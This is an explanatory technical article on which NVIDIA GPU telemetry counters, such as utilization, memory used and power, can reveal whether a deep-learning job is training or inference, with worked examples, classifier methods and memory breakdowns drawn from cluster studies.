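# Which GPU monitoring signals reveal what kind of job is running

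## GPU counters and what it means to identify a job

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations at once, and most deep learning runs on GPUs in data centers. While a GPU works, its driver software reports how busy it is, how much of its memory a program has taken, how much power it draws, how hot it is and how fast its clocks run. Readings like these, when software records them automatically, are called *telemetry*. Operators collect it mostly to catch failing hardware and wasted capacity. MIT's SuperCloud, a research cluster, logs telemetry for every GPU job, as Samsi, Weiss and colleagues describe in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021).

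Operators mostly don't see the code that runs on their GPUs. On a shared cluster or a rented cloud machine, the program belongs to somebody else, and inspecting it would mean inspecting that person's model and data too. What an operator can infer from half a dozen readings per GPU, taken about once a second, depends on which fact about the job they want to know and how much the job's internal behavior affects its power and memory use.

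### What a GPU does during a deep-learning job

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, which copies data into the GPU's memory (*device memory*) and then starts functions on the GPU. The *Programming Model* chapter of NVIDIA's programming documentation calls such a function a *kernel* and starting one a *launch*. One launch can start millions of threads that run the same code across the GPU's *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic. A deep-learning job is a long series of kernels that fetch numbers from device memory, multiply and add them, and write the results back.

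*Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, shows the cycle that training repeats for each batch of examples. The model computes predictions for the batch (the *forward pass*), and a loss function measures how wrong they are. The *backward pass* then works back through the network to compute a gradient for every parameter, which describes how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The *optimizer update* uses these gradients to adjust the parameters. The tutorial also includes a loop for testing the model, which runs only the forward pass and saves memory by turning off gradient computation. Inference, the use of a trained model, also runs only the forward pass and doesn't compute gradients.

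Training does everything inference does, then adds a backward pass and an optimizer update. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much computation per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The optimizer update is much shorter, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that it made training stand out most in recordings from a current probe clamped around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units comparatively inactive, and it appears in their recordings as a brief, deep dip in power. Their probe took ten million samples a second, so the dip may not show up in telemetry reported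 once a second.

Training on many GPUs adds a communication phase, in which the GPUs combine their gradients before updating the model. Computation drops while they exchange data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe the resulting pattern as a high-power compute phase followed by a low-power communication phase, repeating about once a second. Their own traces are simulated, with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. The compute-heavy phase typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to the profiling studies behind *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

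Inference has phases as well. A language model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, generates its answer token by token, then waits for the next request. The power model in *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) assigns peak power to the prompt phase and a baseline level to the waiting. Training has a regular rhythm because the program repeats the same loop, whereas the rhythm of a chat service depends on when users send requests. Serving software also adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model token generation as power fluctuation with no characteristic frequency. An overnight job that processes a fixed set of documents would presumably look steadier than a chat service.

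### The counters

Programs read an NVIDIA GPU's state through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). According to NVIDIA, the command-line tool nvidia-smi is built on NVML. Seven NVML readings matter most for identifying what kind of job is running.

| Signal | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing device memory |
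| Memory used | MB | Device memory currently allocated |
| Power draw | W | Power drawn by the whole board |
| Temperature | °C | Temperature of the GPU core |
| SM clock | MHz | Frequency at which the streaming multiprocessors run |
| Memory clock | MHz | Frequency at which the memory runs |

Both utilization counters are percentages of time, so neither shows how much of the chip or memory a job fills. Rahman and Tajdari add two more counters, for data sent and received over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. All nine are available on every NVIDIA GPU from the Pascal generation onwards, and reading them did not measurably slow the jobs. The counters contain no model weights, training data or application code, which matters a lot if the operator is a cloud company with customers.

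NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) supplies finer-grained *profiling counters*. The *Profiling* chapter of its manual defines about a dozen. SM activity is the fraction of time in which a streaming multiprocessor (SM) had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all SMs. Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication, were working. Another counter gives the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from device memory.

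Counters such as SM activity and tensor activity are probably much better evidence about a deep-learning job, but they are harder to collect. Reading them requires administrator rights, and the available set varies by GPU generation. Some cannot be collected at the same time. On NVIDIA's V100, SM activity and tensor activity need separate passes, so DCGM alternates between them and estimates both. Collection also conflicts with developer tools, and the log has blanks whenever an administrator pauses collection so those tools can run. Slowdown is not much of a concern with DCGM, which NVIDIA describes as low-overhead and suited to continuous monitoring. The 1,200% to 5,300% extra running time that Rahman and Tajdari cite against profiling comes from a system built on Nsight Compute, a tool for debugging individual kernels.

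### Three different questions about a job

An operator trying to identify a GPU job may want to know whether it runs a neural network at all, as opposed to a physics simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. If the operator already knows that it does, the question may be whether the job is training or inference, or which network it runs, such as an image classifier of the ResNet family or a language model like BERT.

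A signal can be good for one of these tasks and useless for another. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, built a classifier with two stages that use different signals. The first stage decides whether a job is AI, using all the signals and relying heavily on how high the readings are, such as peak memory and power draw. For the second stage, which separates training from inference, they removed the absolute levels of memory, power and clocks and kept how the readings change over time. The same model on the same GPU can fill most of the memory and draw a lot of power whether or not it is training, and a classifier that uses the levels is liable to memorize the particular models and GPUs in its examples.

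They also tested whether a static measure, arithmetic intensity (the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic), could distinguish training from other workloads. Of 286 non-training configurations that they ran on an H100 GPU, 101 fell inside the range that training occupies. The configurations were deliberately difficult corner cases, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary inference would be mistaken for training, but it is enough to rule out a simple threshold on arithmetic intensity.

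In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether classifiers could distinguish 26 network architectures using about a minute of data from seven GPU signals. Their best baseline of the kind described below reached 93%. All of the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the signs that separate training from inference could not help distinguish them. Memory footprint may become useful again, since networks differ in size. The 93% is not directly comparable to the 98% that Rahman and Tajdari report for detecting training, because a random guess would be right about 4% of the time among 26 equally common classes but half the time between two.

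For governance proposals, the main question is usually whether a job is training or inference. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and one proposed international agreement would restrict large training runs while leaving inference alone. Rules like these depend on someone knowing when training occurs, which a registry of chips or proof of their location doesn't show. A developer trying to hide training could change how the job runs so that its readings resemble other work, but that is a separate problem from how much accurate readings reveal about ordinary jobs.

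### From readings to a verdict

A classifier rarely gets a job's whole history. It gets a *window*, a stretch of perhaps 30 seconds, and software first boils the window down to a list of numbers called features. *Level features* give the height of a signal, such as its mean or maximum. *Shape features* give the way it varies, such as its spread relative to the mean or its tendency to repeat. An invented job makes this concrete. Suppose an operator records ten seconds from one GPU:

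| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw (W) | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 200 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| GPU utilization (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory used (MB) | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 |

Mean power is 520 W, a level feature. The standard deviation is 160 W, which divided by the mean gives a relative spread of 0.31, a shape feature. *Autocorrelation* measures repetition by correlating the power series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of seconds, called the lag. The correlation is 1 at a lag of five seconds and about −0.22 at two seconds. A job that drew a steady 520 W would have the same mean but a relative spread of zero and no cycle. GPU utilization provides only a level feature here because some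 kernel was always running, and memory used is also flat.

The example uses a five-second cycle for convenience. A cycle of about one second would largely disappear from once-a-second readings, because NVIDIA's averaged power figure covers the last second.

Rahman and Tajdari compute 166 features per window. Of these, 117 are summary statistics (13 for each of nine signals) and 15 are autocorrelations (three signals at five lags each). The rest include ratios between signals, the slope of memory use and the strength of any regular cycle in power.

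A *random forest* uses the listed features to classify the job. It combines many decision trees, each a series of threshold tests on features. For the invented job, one tree might test whether the five-second autocorrelation exceeds 0.6, then whether relative spread exceeds 0.2, and end at a leaf where nearly all the labelled example windows came from training jobs. An algorithm builds the tree from such examples, choosing at each step the test that best separates the classes. A single deep tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples. The forest therefore builds each tree from a different random sample of windows and chooses each test from a few randomly selected features, so that the trees make different mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. If 340 of them classify the invented window as training, the forest's score for training is about 0.85 (some versions average the trees' probabilities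 instead of counting votes). The operator decides what score is high enough to act on.

Trees handle combinations of features naturally, and combinations seem to matter. On the same data, the forest reached 98.2%, while logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8%. A signal that looks weak alone can still be useful, which makes signals harder to rank.

Those percentages are *accuracy*, the share of windows that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy flatters a classifier when one class dominates. Take 100 windows, 90 from inference and 10 from training, and a useless classifier that answers "inference" every time: it scores 90%. The *F1 score* is harder to fool. For each class it combines precision (of the windows given this label, the share that deserved it) with recall (of the windows that deserved it, the share that got it):

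F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, however rare each class is. The useless classifier gets 0.95 for inference and 0 for training, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. In real results, the gap between accuracy and macro-F1 is usually small but worth checking. Gargiulo and Kulp report 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955 on a corpus in which more than half of the recordings are training, which suggests that errors were more common in the smaller classes.

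A classifier's score also depends on how the windows are divided between training and testing. Rahman and Tajdari cut 1,396 runs into 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, starting a new one every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. A random division would put near-copies of the test windows in the training set, and the classifier could score well by recognizing individual runs. A *grouped split* prevents this by keeping all the windows of a run on the same side. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four. What counts as a group depends on the claim. Gargiulo and Kulp grouped by model, so a classifier tested on Qwen3-14B, for example, was trained without any recordings of that model. This is a stricter test than grouping by run, and closer to the situation of an operator looking at a customer's unfamiliar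 network.

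## GPU utilization and memory utilization

NVML returns GPU utilization and memory utilization together. GPU utilization is the share of time a kernel was running, and memory utilization is the share of time device memory was being read or written. Both cover the past sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and one second depending on the product, according to NVIDIA's reference page for *nvmlUtilization_t*.

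If a monitor polls once a second and the sample period is also one second, the readings cover the whole run. If the sample period is a sixth of a second, each reading covers only the last sixth of a second before the poll, and a half-second pause can appear as a zero or be missed. Polling faster doesn't necessarily add much. SuperCloud's monitors query nvidia-smi every 100 milliseconds, according to Samsi and colleagues. That interval is less than the shortest sample period, so consecutive readings must partly overlap.

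### What memory utilization is not

Memory utilization measures the share of time a GPU spends reading or writing its memory, not the share of memory a job has filled. Samsi et al. and Tang et al. both describe it as the "percentage of memory utilized", which is easily misread as the share filled. A language model that is loaded on a GPU and waiting for a request may fill most of the memory while memory utilization is zero. A small program that continuously loops over the same two gigabytes can push memory utilization close to 100% with the memory nearly empty.

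SuperCloud's own data contradict the description of memory utilization as the share of memory filled. All its GPUs have 32 GB of memory, so that share would be memory used divided by a constant, and the two measures would rank jobs identically. But Samsi and colleagues found that, across jobs, memory used had little correlation with the other counters, while memory utilization was highly correlated with GPU utilization, power draw and temperature. Memory utilization behaves like a measure of activity, as NVIDIA's definition implies.

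In *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, Li, Arora and colleagues studied jobs on the same cluster and described the counter more accurately, as the percentage of memory bandwidth used. That still isn't quite right, because bandwidth is measured in bytes per second, while the counter measures time. The median job in their data had a memory utilization of 2% and filled 9% of the memory.

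DCGM adds to the confusion by naming its field for this counter MEM_COPY_UTIL. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* describes the field only as "Memory Utilization", while Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, which documents a telemetry pipeline, describes it as a percentage of time. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) interprets it as activity of the copy engine, the hardware that moves blocks of data, and uses "memory utilization" for the share of memory filled. Anyone comparing figures from two clusters should check which quantity each cluster logged.

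### Why GPU utilization saturates

GPU utilization depends on whether a kernel is running, not on how much of the chip it uses. Streaming multiprocessor (SM) activity is a profiling counter that averages over all the SMs on the chip. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 SMs. The table compares the ideal readings of both metrics for four invented jobs over one second.

| What runs during the second | GPU utilization | SM activity |
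|---|---|---|
| A kernel on all 108 SMs, the whole time | 100% | 100% |
| A kernel on 27 SMs, the whole time | 100% | 25% |
| A kernel on one SM, the whole time | 100% | 0.9% |
| A kernel on all 108 SMs, for a quarter of the time | 25% | 25% |

A job that leaves 107 of a GPU's 108 SMs idle has the same GPU utilization as one that uses them all. SM activity differs between these two jobs, but it is the same whether a quarter of the SMs work all the time or all of them work a quarter of the time. NVIDIA also warns that an SM counts as active even while its threads are waiting for data from memory.

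The level of GPU utilization helps distinguish an idle GPU from a busy one, but little else. A job's peak utilization is especially uninformative. Of the 118,276 jobs that Sencan and colleagues examined on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer for open science, 63% reached at least 75% GPU utilization at some point and 14% never rose above zero. On SuperCloud, 22% of jobs reached 100% at some point, although Li and colleagues found that the median job averaged 16%. The average is more useful, but mainly as a measure of how long the GPU sat idle. A well-tuned language model training job and a well-tuned fluid simulation can both average 99%.

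### Dips, gaps and bursts

A busy GPU reads 100%, so GPU utilization can reveal the kind of job mostly when it drops. During training, the CPU loads and prepares each batch of examples, and if the next batch is late, no kernel runs until it arrives. The program also periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's parameters from which it can restart after a failure, and the GPU may wait while the CPU writes the copy to disk. Many programs also pause training at intervals to evaluate the model on examples held back for testing. Evaluation can keep the GPU just as busy as training, so utilization may dip only when the program switches between the two.

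Late batches can cause a dip every second or so, but checkpoints and evaluations may be minutes or hours apart, so a classifier that uses 30-second windows will usually miss them.

Communication between GPUs may not cause a dip in GPU utilization, because NVIDIA's communication library exchanges gradients by running its own kernels, which count towards utilization like any others. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* notes that the counter can stay high through synchronization and stalls. GPU utilization could therefore stay at 100% while power alternates between high and low, as it does in the large training runs that Kimpson and colleagues model.

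In inference, the GPU is idle between requests. Suppose a training job and a chat service each leave the GPU idle for six seconds out of thirty, so both average 80% utilization. A slow data loader makes the training job pause for one second after every four seconds of work, so it switches between busy and idle 11 times. The chat service gets no requests for six seconds in the middle of the window, so it switches twice. Rahman and Tajdari compute such features for inference, including the idle fraction and the number of utilization transitions.

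Rahman and Tajdari didn't test multi-user inference serving, so it is unclear how well such features would work on a real service. A popular service has requests queued at all hours, so its GPUs would have few idle gaps, and features based on idle time would have little to measure.

Real jobs are also less regular than the loop in a tutorial. Li and colleagues recorded 2,149 SuperCloud jobs at 100-millisecond intervals and divided each into active phases, when the job used the GPU, and idle phases, when only the CPU was working. The median job was active for 84% of its run, but a quarter of the jobs were active for 14% or less. Within the median job, the standard deviation of phase length was 126% of the mean for idle phases and 169% for active phases, whereas a strict cycle would give values near zero.

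Training steps could still follow a steady rhythm within the active phases. Researchers also write and debug programs on SuperCloud, so many of these jobs would have stopped and started for reasons unrelated to training. Even so, the finding means that irregular gaps are weak evidence of inference. Tang and colleagues found that the variance of GPU utilization was among the most useful features for recognizing network architectures on the same cluster, so the variation is of some use even when it isn't periodic.

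### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A kernel is *compute-bound* if the speed of the arithmetic units limits it, and *memory-bound* if it spends its time waiting for data. A GPU's balance point is its peak calculation rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. Kernels whose arithmetic intensity (calculations per byte) is below that point are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

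NVIDIA reports that an A100's tensor cores reached about 253 trillion half-precision operations per second under a synthetic test load, and that its memory can move at most 1.555 trillion bytes per second. To keep the tensor cores working at that rate, a job has to perform roughly 163 operations on each byte it fetches. The test load was an extreme case of compute-bound work, with tensor activity at about 93% and memory activity at zero.

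With only the basic counters, the closest available indicator of whether a job is memory-bound or compute-bound is memory utilization divided by GPU utilization. The division removes the effect of idle time, which lowers both readings. If a job averages 30% memory utilization and 40% GPU utilization, and nearly all its memory traffic occurs while kernels are running, then the memory is busy for about three-quarters of the time that kernels run, which suggests the job is memory-bound. A job with the same 30% memory utilization but 100% GPU utilization has a ratio of 0.3 and is more likely compute-bound.

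The ratio is rough because both numbers measure shares of time rather than bytes moved or arithmetic done. A job with a low ratio may be limited by neither memory bandwidth nor arithmetic throughput, for example if it runs a long chain of small kernels that each use a small part of the chip. NVIDIA cautions that even a high value in one profiling counter doesn't prove that a job is compute-bound or memory-bound, and recommends comparing several counters over a representative interval.

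Labeling a job compute-bound or memory-bound also doesn't establish whether it is training. Generating text one token at a time tends to be memory-bound, but Rahman and Tajdari found in their sweep of inference settings that processing a prompt has nearly the arithmetic intensity of training.

### What profiling counters add: jobs on Perlmutter

*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) best shows how GPU utilization relates to the finer counters. It covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter's A100 GPUs in March 2025, with DCGM readings every ten seconds. It excludes jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with an average GPU utilization below 1%.

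To separate compute-bound from memory-bound jobs, they used the counters for floating-point activity (the share of cycles in which a given type of arithmetic unit was working) and for memory activity (the share with device-memory traffic). Most of their results use the units for double precision, or FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation. They multiplied each activity by the hardware's peak to estimate the arithmetic intensity of every reading, then compared it with the balance point:

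(FP64 activity × peak FP64 rate) / (memory activity × peak bandwidth) > peak FP64 rate / peak bandwidth

The peaks cancel, so a reading counts as compute-bound exactly when FP64 activity is higher than memory activity. For example, a reading with 30% FP64 activity and 40% memory activity is memory-bound. Each job gets the label that the majority of its readings have, and 81% of the jobs were labeled memory-bound.

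That figure is weak evidence about deep learning. A model that trains in half precision may barely use the FP64 units, and this test would then classify it as memory-bound if it had any memory traffic, however heavily it used the tensor cores. Cankur and colleagues found similar proportions when they used the other arithmetic units, so the result is not specific to FP64. But Perlmutter mostly runs scientific software, with 44% of jobs using only FP64 arithmetic, and the proportions could be quite different on a cluster that mostly runs language models.

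Across jobs, average GPU utilization correlated strongly with power draw (0.78), temperature (0.77) and SM activity (0.76), and less strongly with memory activity (0.58). These are rank correlations, for which 1 would mean that both counters put the jobs in the same order. The relation also depended on the kind of work:

| Correlation of GPU utilization with | Compute-bound jobs | Memory-bound jobs |
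|---|---|---|
| FP64 activity | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Memory activity | 0.10 | 0.57 |

GPU utilization can saturate even though its correlation with SM activity is 0.76. The correlation compares averages over whole jobs, and jobs differ enormously in how much of their time they leave the GPU idle. Idle time lowers every activity counter, so these differences alone can produce a strong correlation. Among jobs that keep a kernel running throughout, GPU utilization is constant and can't correlate with anything.

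The most useful information missing from GPU utilization is the type of arithmetic a job uses. Jobs that used only FP64 averaged 36% GPU utilization and jobs that used only single precision (FP32) averaged 34%, so the two groups are almost indistinguishable by this metric, while the floating-point counters separate them completely. No utilization level identifies tensor-core work either. Jobs that combined tensor cores with FP64 or FP32 averaged 50% and 46%, but jobs that used tensor cores alone averaged 20%. Heavy FP64 activity would probably be strong evidence that a job is a simulation rather than a neural network, since deep learning rarely needs that precision.

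Averaging over a job's GPUs can also hide idle ones. Perlmutter allocates whole nodes of four GPUs, and 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of them. One GPU at 100% and three idle ones average 25%, which looks like light use of all four. A monitor used to identify jobs should keep each GPU's readings separate.

Cankur and colleagues also measured how unevenly each job used its GPUs over time:

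temporal imbalance = 1 − (mean reading / highest reading)

Jobs with high GPU utilization reportedly had low imbalance, but this mostly follows from how imbalance is calculated. For a single GPU that reaches 100% at any point, imbalance is one minus average utilization. The measure also ignores the order of the readings, so it can't be used to distinguish a regular training cycle from random gaps. Readings ten seconds apart would miss most training steps anyway.

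Cankur and colleagues found that, at comparable GPU-hours, memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound ones, which they connect to the large amount of energy needed to move data. But the median compute-bound job had a temporal imbalance of 0.89, meaning its least steady GPU averaged only 11% of its own peak utilization, while the median for memory-bound jobs was 0.53. Long idle stretches in compute-bound jobs might explain much of the energy difference, so this evidence doesn't justify treating high power as a sign of memory-bound work.

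Counters like these may become easier to collect. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a presentation by Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), describes GPM, an NVML interface that provides more and better data than nvidia-smi without the additional software DCGM requires.

### How the same model can give different readings

An operator who learns what a given model looks like in these two counters may fail to recognize it next week, because the user has changed a setting. Batch size is the most important such setting, since it changes arithmetic intensity directly. Consider one layer of a network that multiplies a batch of B rows (one row per token, say) by a square table of d × d weights, with two bytes per number. The layer performs 2Bd² operations. It reads 2d² bytes of weights and reads and writes another 4Bd bytes for the rows themselves, so

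arithmetic intensity = 2Bd² / (2d² + 4Bd) = Bd / (d + 2B)

With d = 4,096, a single row gives an intensity of about 1, 32 rows give about 32, and 512 rows give about 410. Intensity reaches 163, the balance point from NVIDIA's A100 test, at around 177 rows. The same layer is memory-bound below that size and compute-bound above it. A real network also includes operations with lower intensity, so the change would be more gradual.

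The formula also explains why token-by-token generation is usually memory-bound. Each request contributes only one row at a time, while training and prompt processing handle hundreds or thousands of tokens together. Batching enough requests raises this layer's intensity, just as a bigger training batch does.

Small batches also affect GPU utilization. Their kernels finish quickly, and the GPU is briefly idle whenever the CPU can't launch the next one in time. If the CPU keeps up, GPU utilization stays at 100% even though the kernels are too small to fill the chip.

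Data loading speed can change both GPU utilization and memory utilization, even when the GPU's work stays the same. Suppose a training step needs 0.3 seconds on the GPU, but the CPU takes 0.5 seconds to prepare each batch. Even if the CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU is running, the GPU is busy only 60% of the time. If the user assigns more CPU cores to loading and batches arrive every 0.3 seconds, GPU utilization rises to nearly 100%. If memory is busy for 40% of the kernels' running time, memory utilization rises from 24% to nearly 40%. The ratio of memory utilization to GPU utilization stays at 0.4, so it is a steadier feature than either counter alone when only data loading speed varies. A change in batch size can still change the ratio.

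Sharing a GPU causes a different problem, because NVML's two percentages cover the whole device rather than each job. If two jobs each keep a kernel running 60% of the time, at independent moments and without slowing each other down, GPU utilization is 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Each job's kernels fill many of the other's gaps, which hides most of the pauses that might have identified either job. A training job and a chat service sharing a GPU could produce readings typical of neither.

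NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature reduces this mixing by splitting a supported GPU into up to seven instances, and NVIDIA says DCGM can report metrics for each one. Without such a split, the device's readings combine all the jobs sharing the GPU. Neither SuperCloud nor Perlmutter put different users' jobs on the same GPU during these studies, so their data don't show how much sharing would obscure the readings. Li and colleagues recommend developing tools for more sharing, since most jobs use so little of the hardware. An operator who followed that advice would need fewer GPUs but would have telemetry that is harder to interpret.

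## Memory used

Memory used hardly changes when a slow data loader or a quiet hour on a chat service lowers GPU utilization, because a program keeps its memory while it waits. The reading often shows little of the difference between training and inference, even though training a typical language model takes eight times as much memory before activations and caches are counted. Training needs more because it has to keep several numbers for every one that inference needs.

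### What fills the memory

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemized the memory that training needs when it uses Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, in *mixed precision*. Mixed-precision training does the forward and backward passes in 16-bit numbers but updates a 32-bit copy of the weights. Adam also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient's square (the variance). For a model with 7 billion parameters, the bill is:

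| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The last three rows make up the *optimizer state*, which accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes. Inference needs only the first row, 14 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, but it is a convention for one common setup, and other training recipes give different totals.

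Training also has to hold *activations*, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Their size depends on how much data the model processes at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB for activations when a batch contains 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each. The same model's weights, gradients and optimizer state take 24 GB. Training also uses temporary buffers, and a single 32-bit buffer for all of GPT-2's gradients takes another 6 GB.

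Inference can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A language model does, however, build up a *key-value cache* (KV cache), which stores two vectors per token in each attention layer so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. NVIDIA's *Memory Usage of TensorRT-LLM*, the documentation of a serving engine, gives the dimensions of this cache, from which its size follows:

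bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

If the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 numbers stored in 16 bits, each token takes about half a megabyte of cache. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then takes 2.1 GB, and 46 simultaneous conversations take about 99 GB. With the weights included, the inference job uses roughly 112 GB, the same as the training job before its activations. Many newer models need much less cache because they share keys and values between heads, but a busy server can still hold far more cache than weights.

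### Why the reading hides the difference

A serving engine reserves memory for the cache when it starts, before any conversations arrive, and NVML counts the reserved memory as used even if the cache is empty. In *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a discussion on the code repository of the serving engine vLLM, a reply attributes the extra memory to this reservation.

Inference engines claim most of a GPU's memory by default. vLLM took 90% in version 0.18.1 for the weights, the cache and everything else it needed, and a later version raised the share to 92%. vLLM's current documentation describes a different method for NVIDIA GPUs, in which the engine runs a warmup, measures the free memory and sizes the cache to fit, with a default limit of 100%. TensorRT-LLM loads the model first and then gives the cache 90% of the remaining memory, according to NVIDIA's *useful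 runtime flags*. SGLang reserves a fixed share for the weights and cache together, 90% by default, according to its *Server Arguments*.

Training jobs can reserve memory too. According to JAX's *GPU memory allocation* page, JAX, a library for both training and inference, takes 75% of the GPU's total memory when it runs its first operation, and TensorFlow, another deep-learning library, also reserves memory by default.

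On an 80 GB GPU, these defaults would produce roughly the following readings for models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, both with 16-bit weights. The figures exclude activations and the driver's small overhead.

| Software | Weights of 14 GB | Weights of 2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.18.1 (90% of total) | 72 GB | 72 GB |
| vLLM, later version (92% of total) | 74 GB | 74 GB |
| vLLM, current (sized after warmup) | close to 80 GB | close to 80 GB |
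| TensorRT-LLM (90% of the remainder) | 73 GB | 72 GB |
| SGLang (90% for weights and cache) | 72 GB | 72 GB |
| JAX (75% of total) | 60 GB | 60 GB |

One model is seven times the size of the other, but their memory readings differ by a gigabyte at most. For inference under these defaults, memory used mostly reflects the size of the card. Users can change the settings, and not every server fills its GPU. A user in the vLLM discussion, serving a model across eight GPUs, saw only 50 of 80 GB in use on each. The share of the reserved cache in use would be a better guide to what the service is doing. vLLM tracks this in its server metrics, according to the vLLM forum thread *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint*, but NVML has no counter for it.

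PyTorch requests memory as the program needs it, rather than reserving a fixed share, and keeps freed memory to reuse later. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* notes that nvidia-smi still shows this unused memory as used. The reading therefore tends to stay at the job's highest demand so far, and falls mainly when the program empties the cache or when PyTorch runs short of memory and returns unused blocks. NVIDIA warns of a similar effect with TensorRT-LLM, where nvidia-smi may show high memory use even after a session has ended and returned its memory to the driver's pool.

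Rounding also adds a little to the memory used. When PyTorch needs a new block, it allocates at least 2 MB, and 20 MB if the request is between 1 and 10 MB (zdevito, 2022, *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator*). Free memory can also end up in pieces too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large training runs fail for lack of memory when, in extreme cases, over 30% of it was still available.

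### The same training job at different levels

On the training side, the factor of eight shrinks for other reasons. Batch size has the most direct effect, because activation memory grows in proportion to it. If 32 sequences take 60 GB in the GPT-2 example, then eight take about 15 GB, and the total falls from 84 GB to 39 GB. Activation recomputation discards most activations and calculates them again in the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that it cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. Training the same model with the same batch of 32 sequences can therefore use 84 GB or 32 GB, depending on whether recomputation is turned on.

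Large training jobs also divide their memory among GPUs. In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds all 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* introduced three stages of *sharding*, in which each GPU keeps only a part of the optimizer state, then of the gradients as well, and finally of the weights too. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) works through the cost of each stage. With N GPUs and the same 7 billion parameters, each GPU holds:

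| What the GPUs divide | Bytes per parameter | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/N | 38.5 GB | 29.3 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 26.3 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Everything | 16/N | 14 GB | 1.8 GB |

Full sharding of a training job across eight GPUs leaves 14 GB on each, the same as one complete set of weights for inference. Activations and buffers use additional memory, but a reading from one GPU doesn't show how much of the total they account for.

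Adding up the memory used by all the GPUs in a job helps somewhat to tell training from inference. A training job that uses 14 GB on each of eight GPUs totals 112 GB, whereas an inference job that splits the same model's weights over eight GPUs needs only 14 GB in total. The sum is useful only if the operator knows which GPUs belong to the same job and no software has reserved memory in advance. It is also ambiguous, since eight GPUs that each hold a full inference copy of the model add up to 112 GB too.

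Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can use about as much memory on a single GPU as inference. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added weights need gradients and optimizer state. At 16 bytes each, 40 million added weights take 0.64 GB. With the frozen weights in 16 bits, the job needs 14.6 GB before activations, compared with 14 GB for inference before the KV cache. The backward pass still runs through the frozen layers and needs stored activations, so the fine-tuning reading would be higher than 14.6 GB, but a modest KV cache could easily raise the inference reading to the same level.

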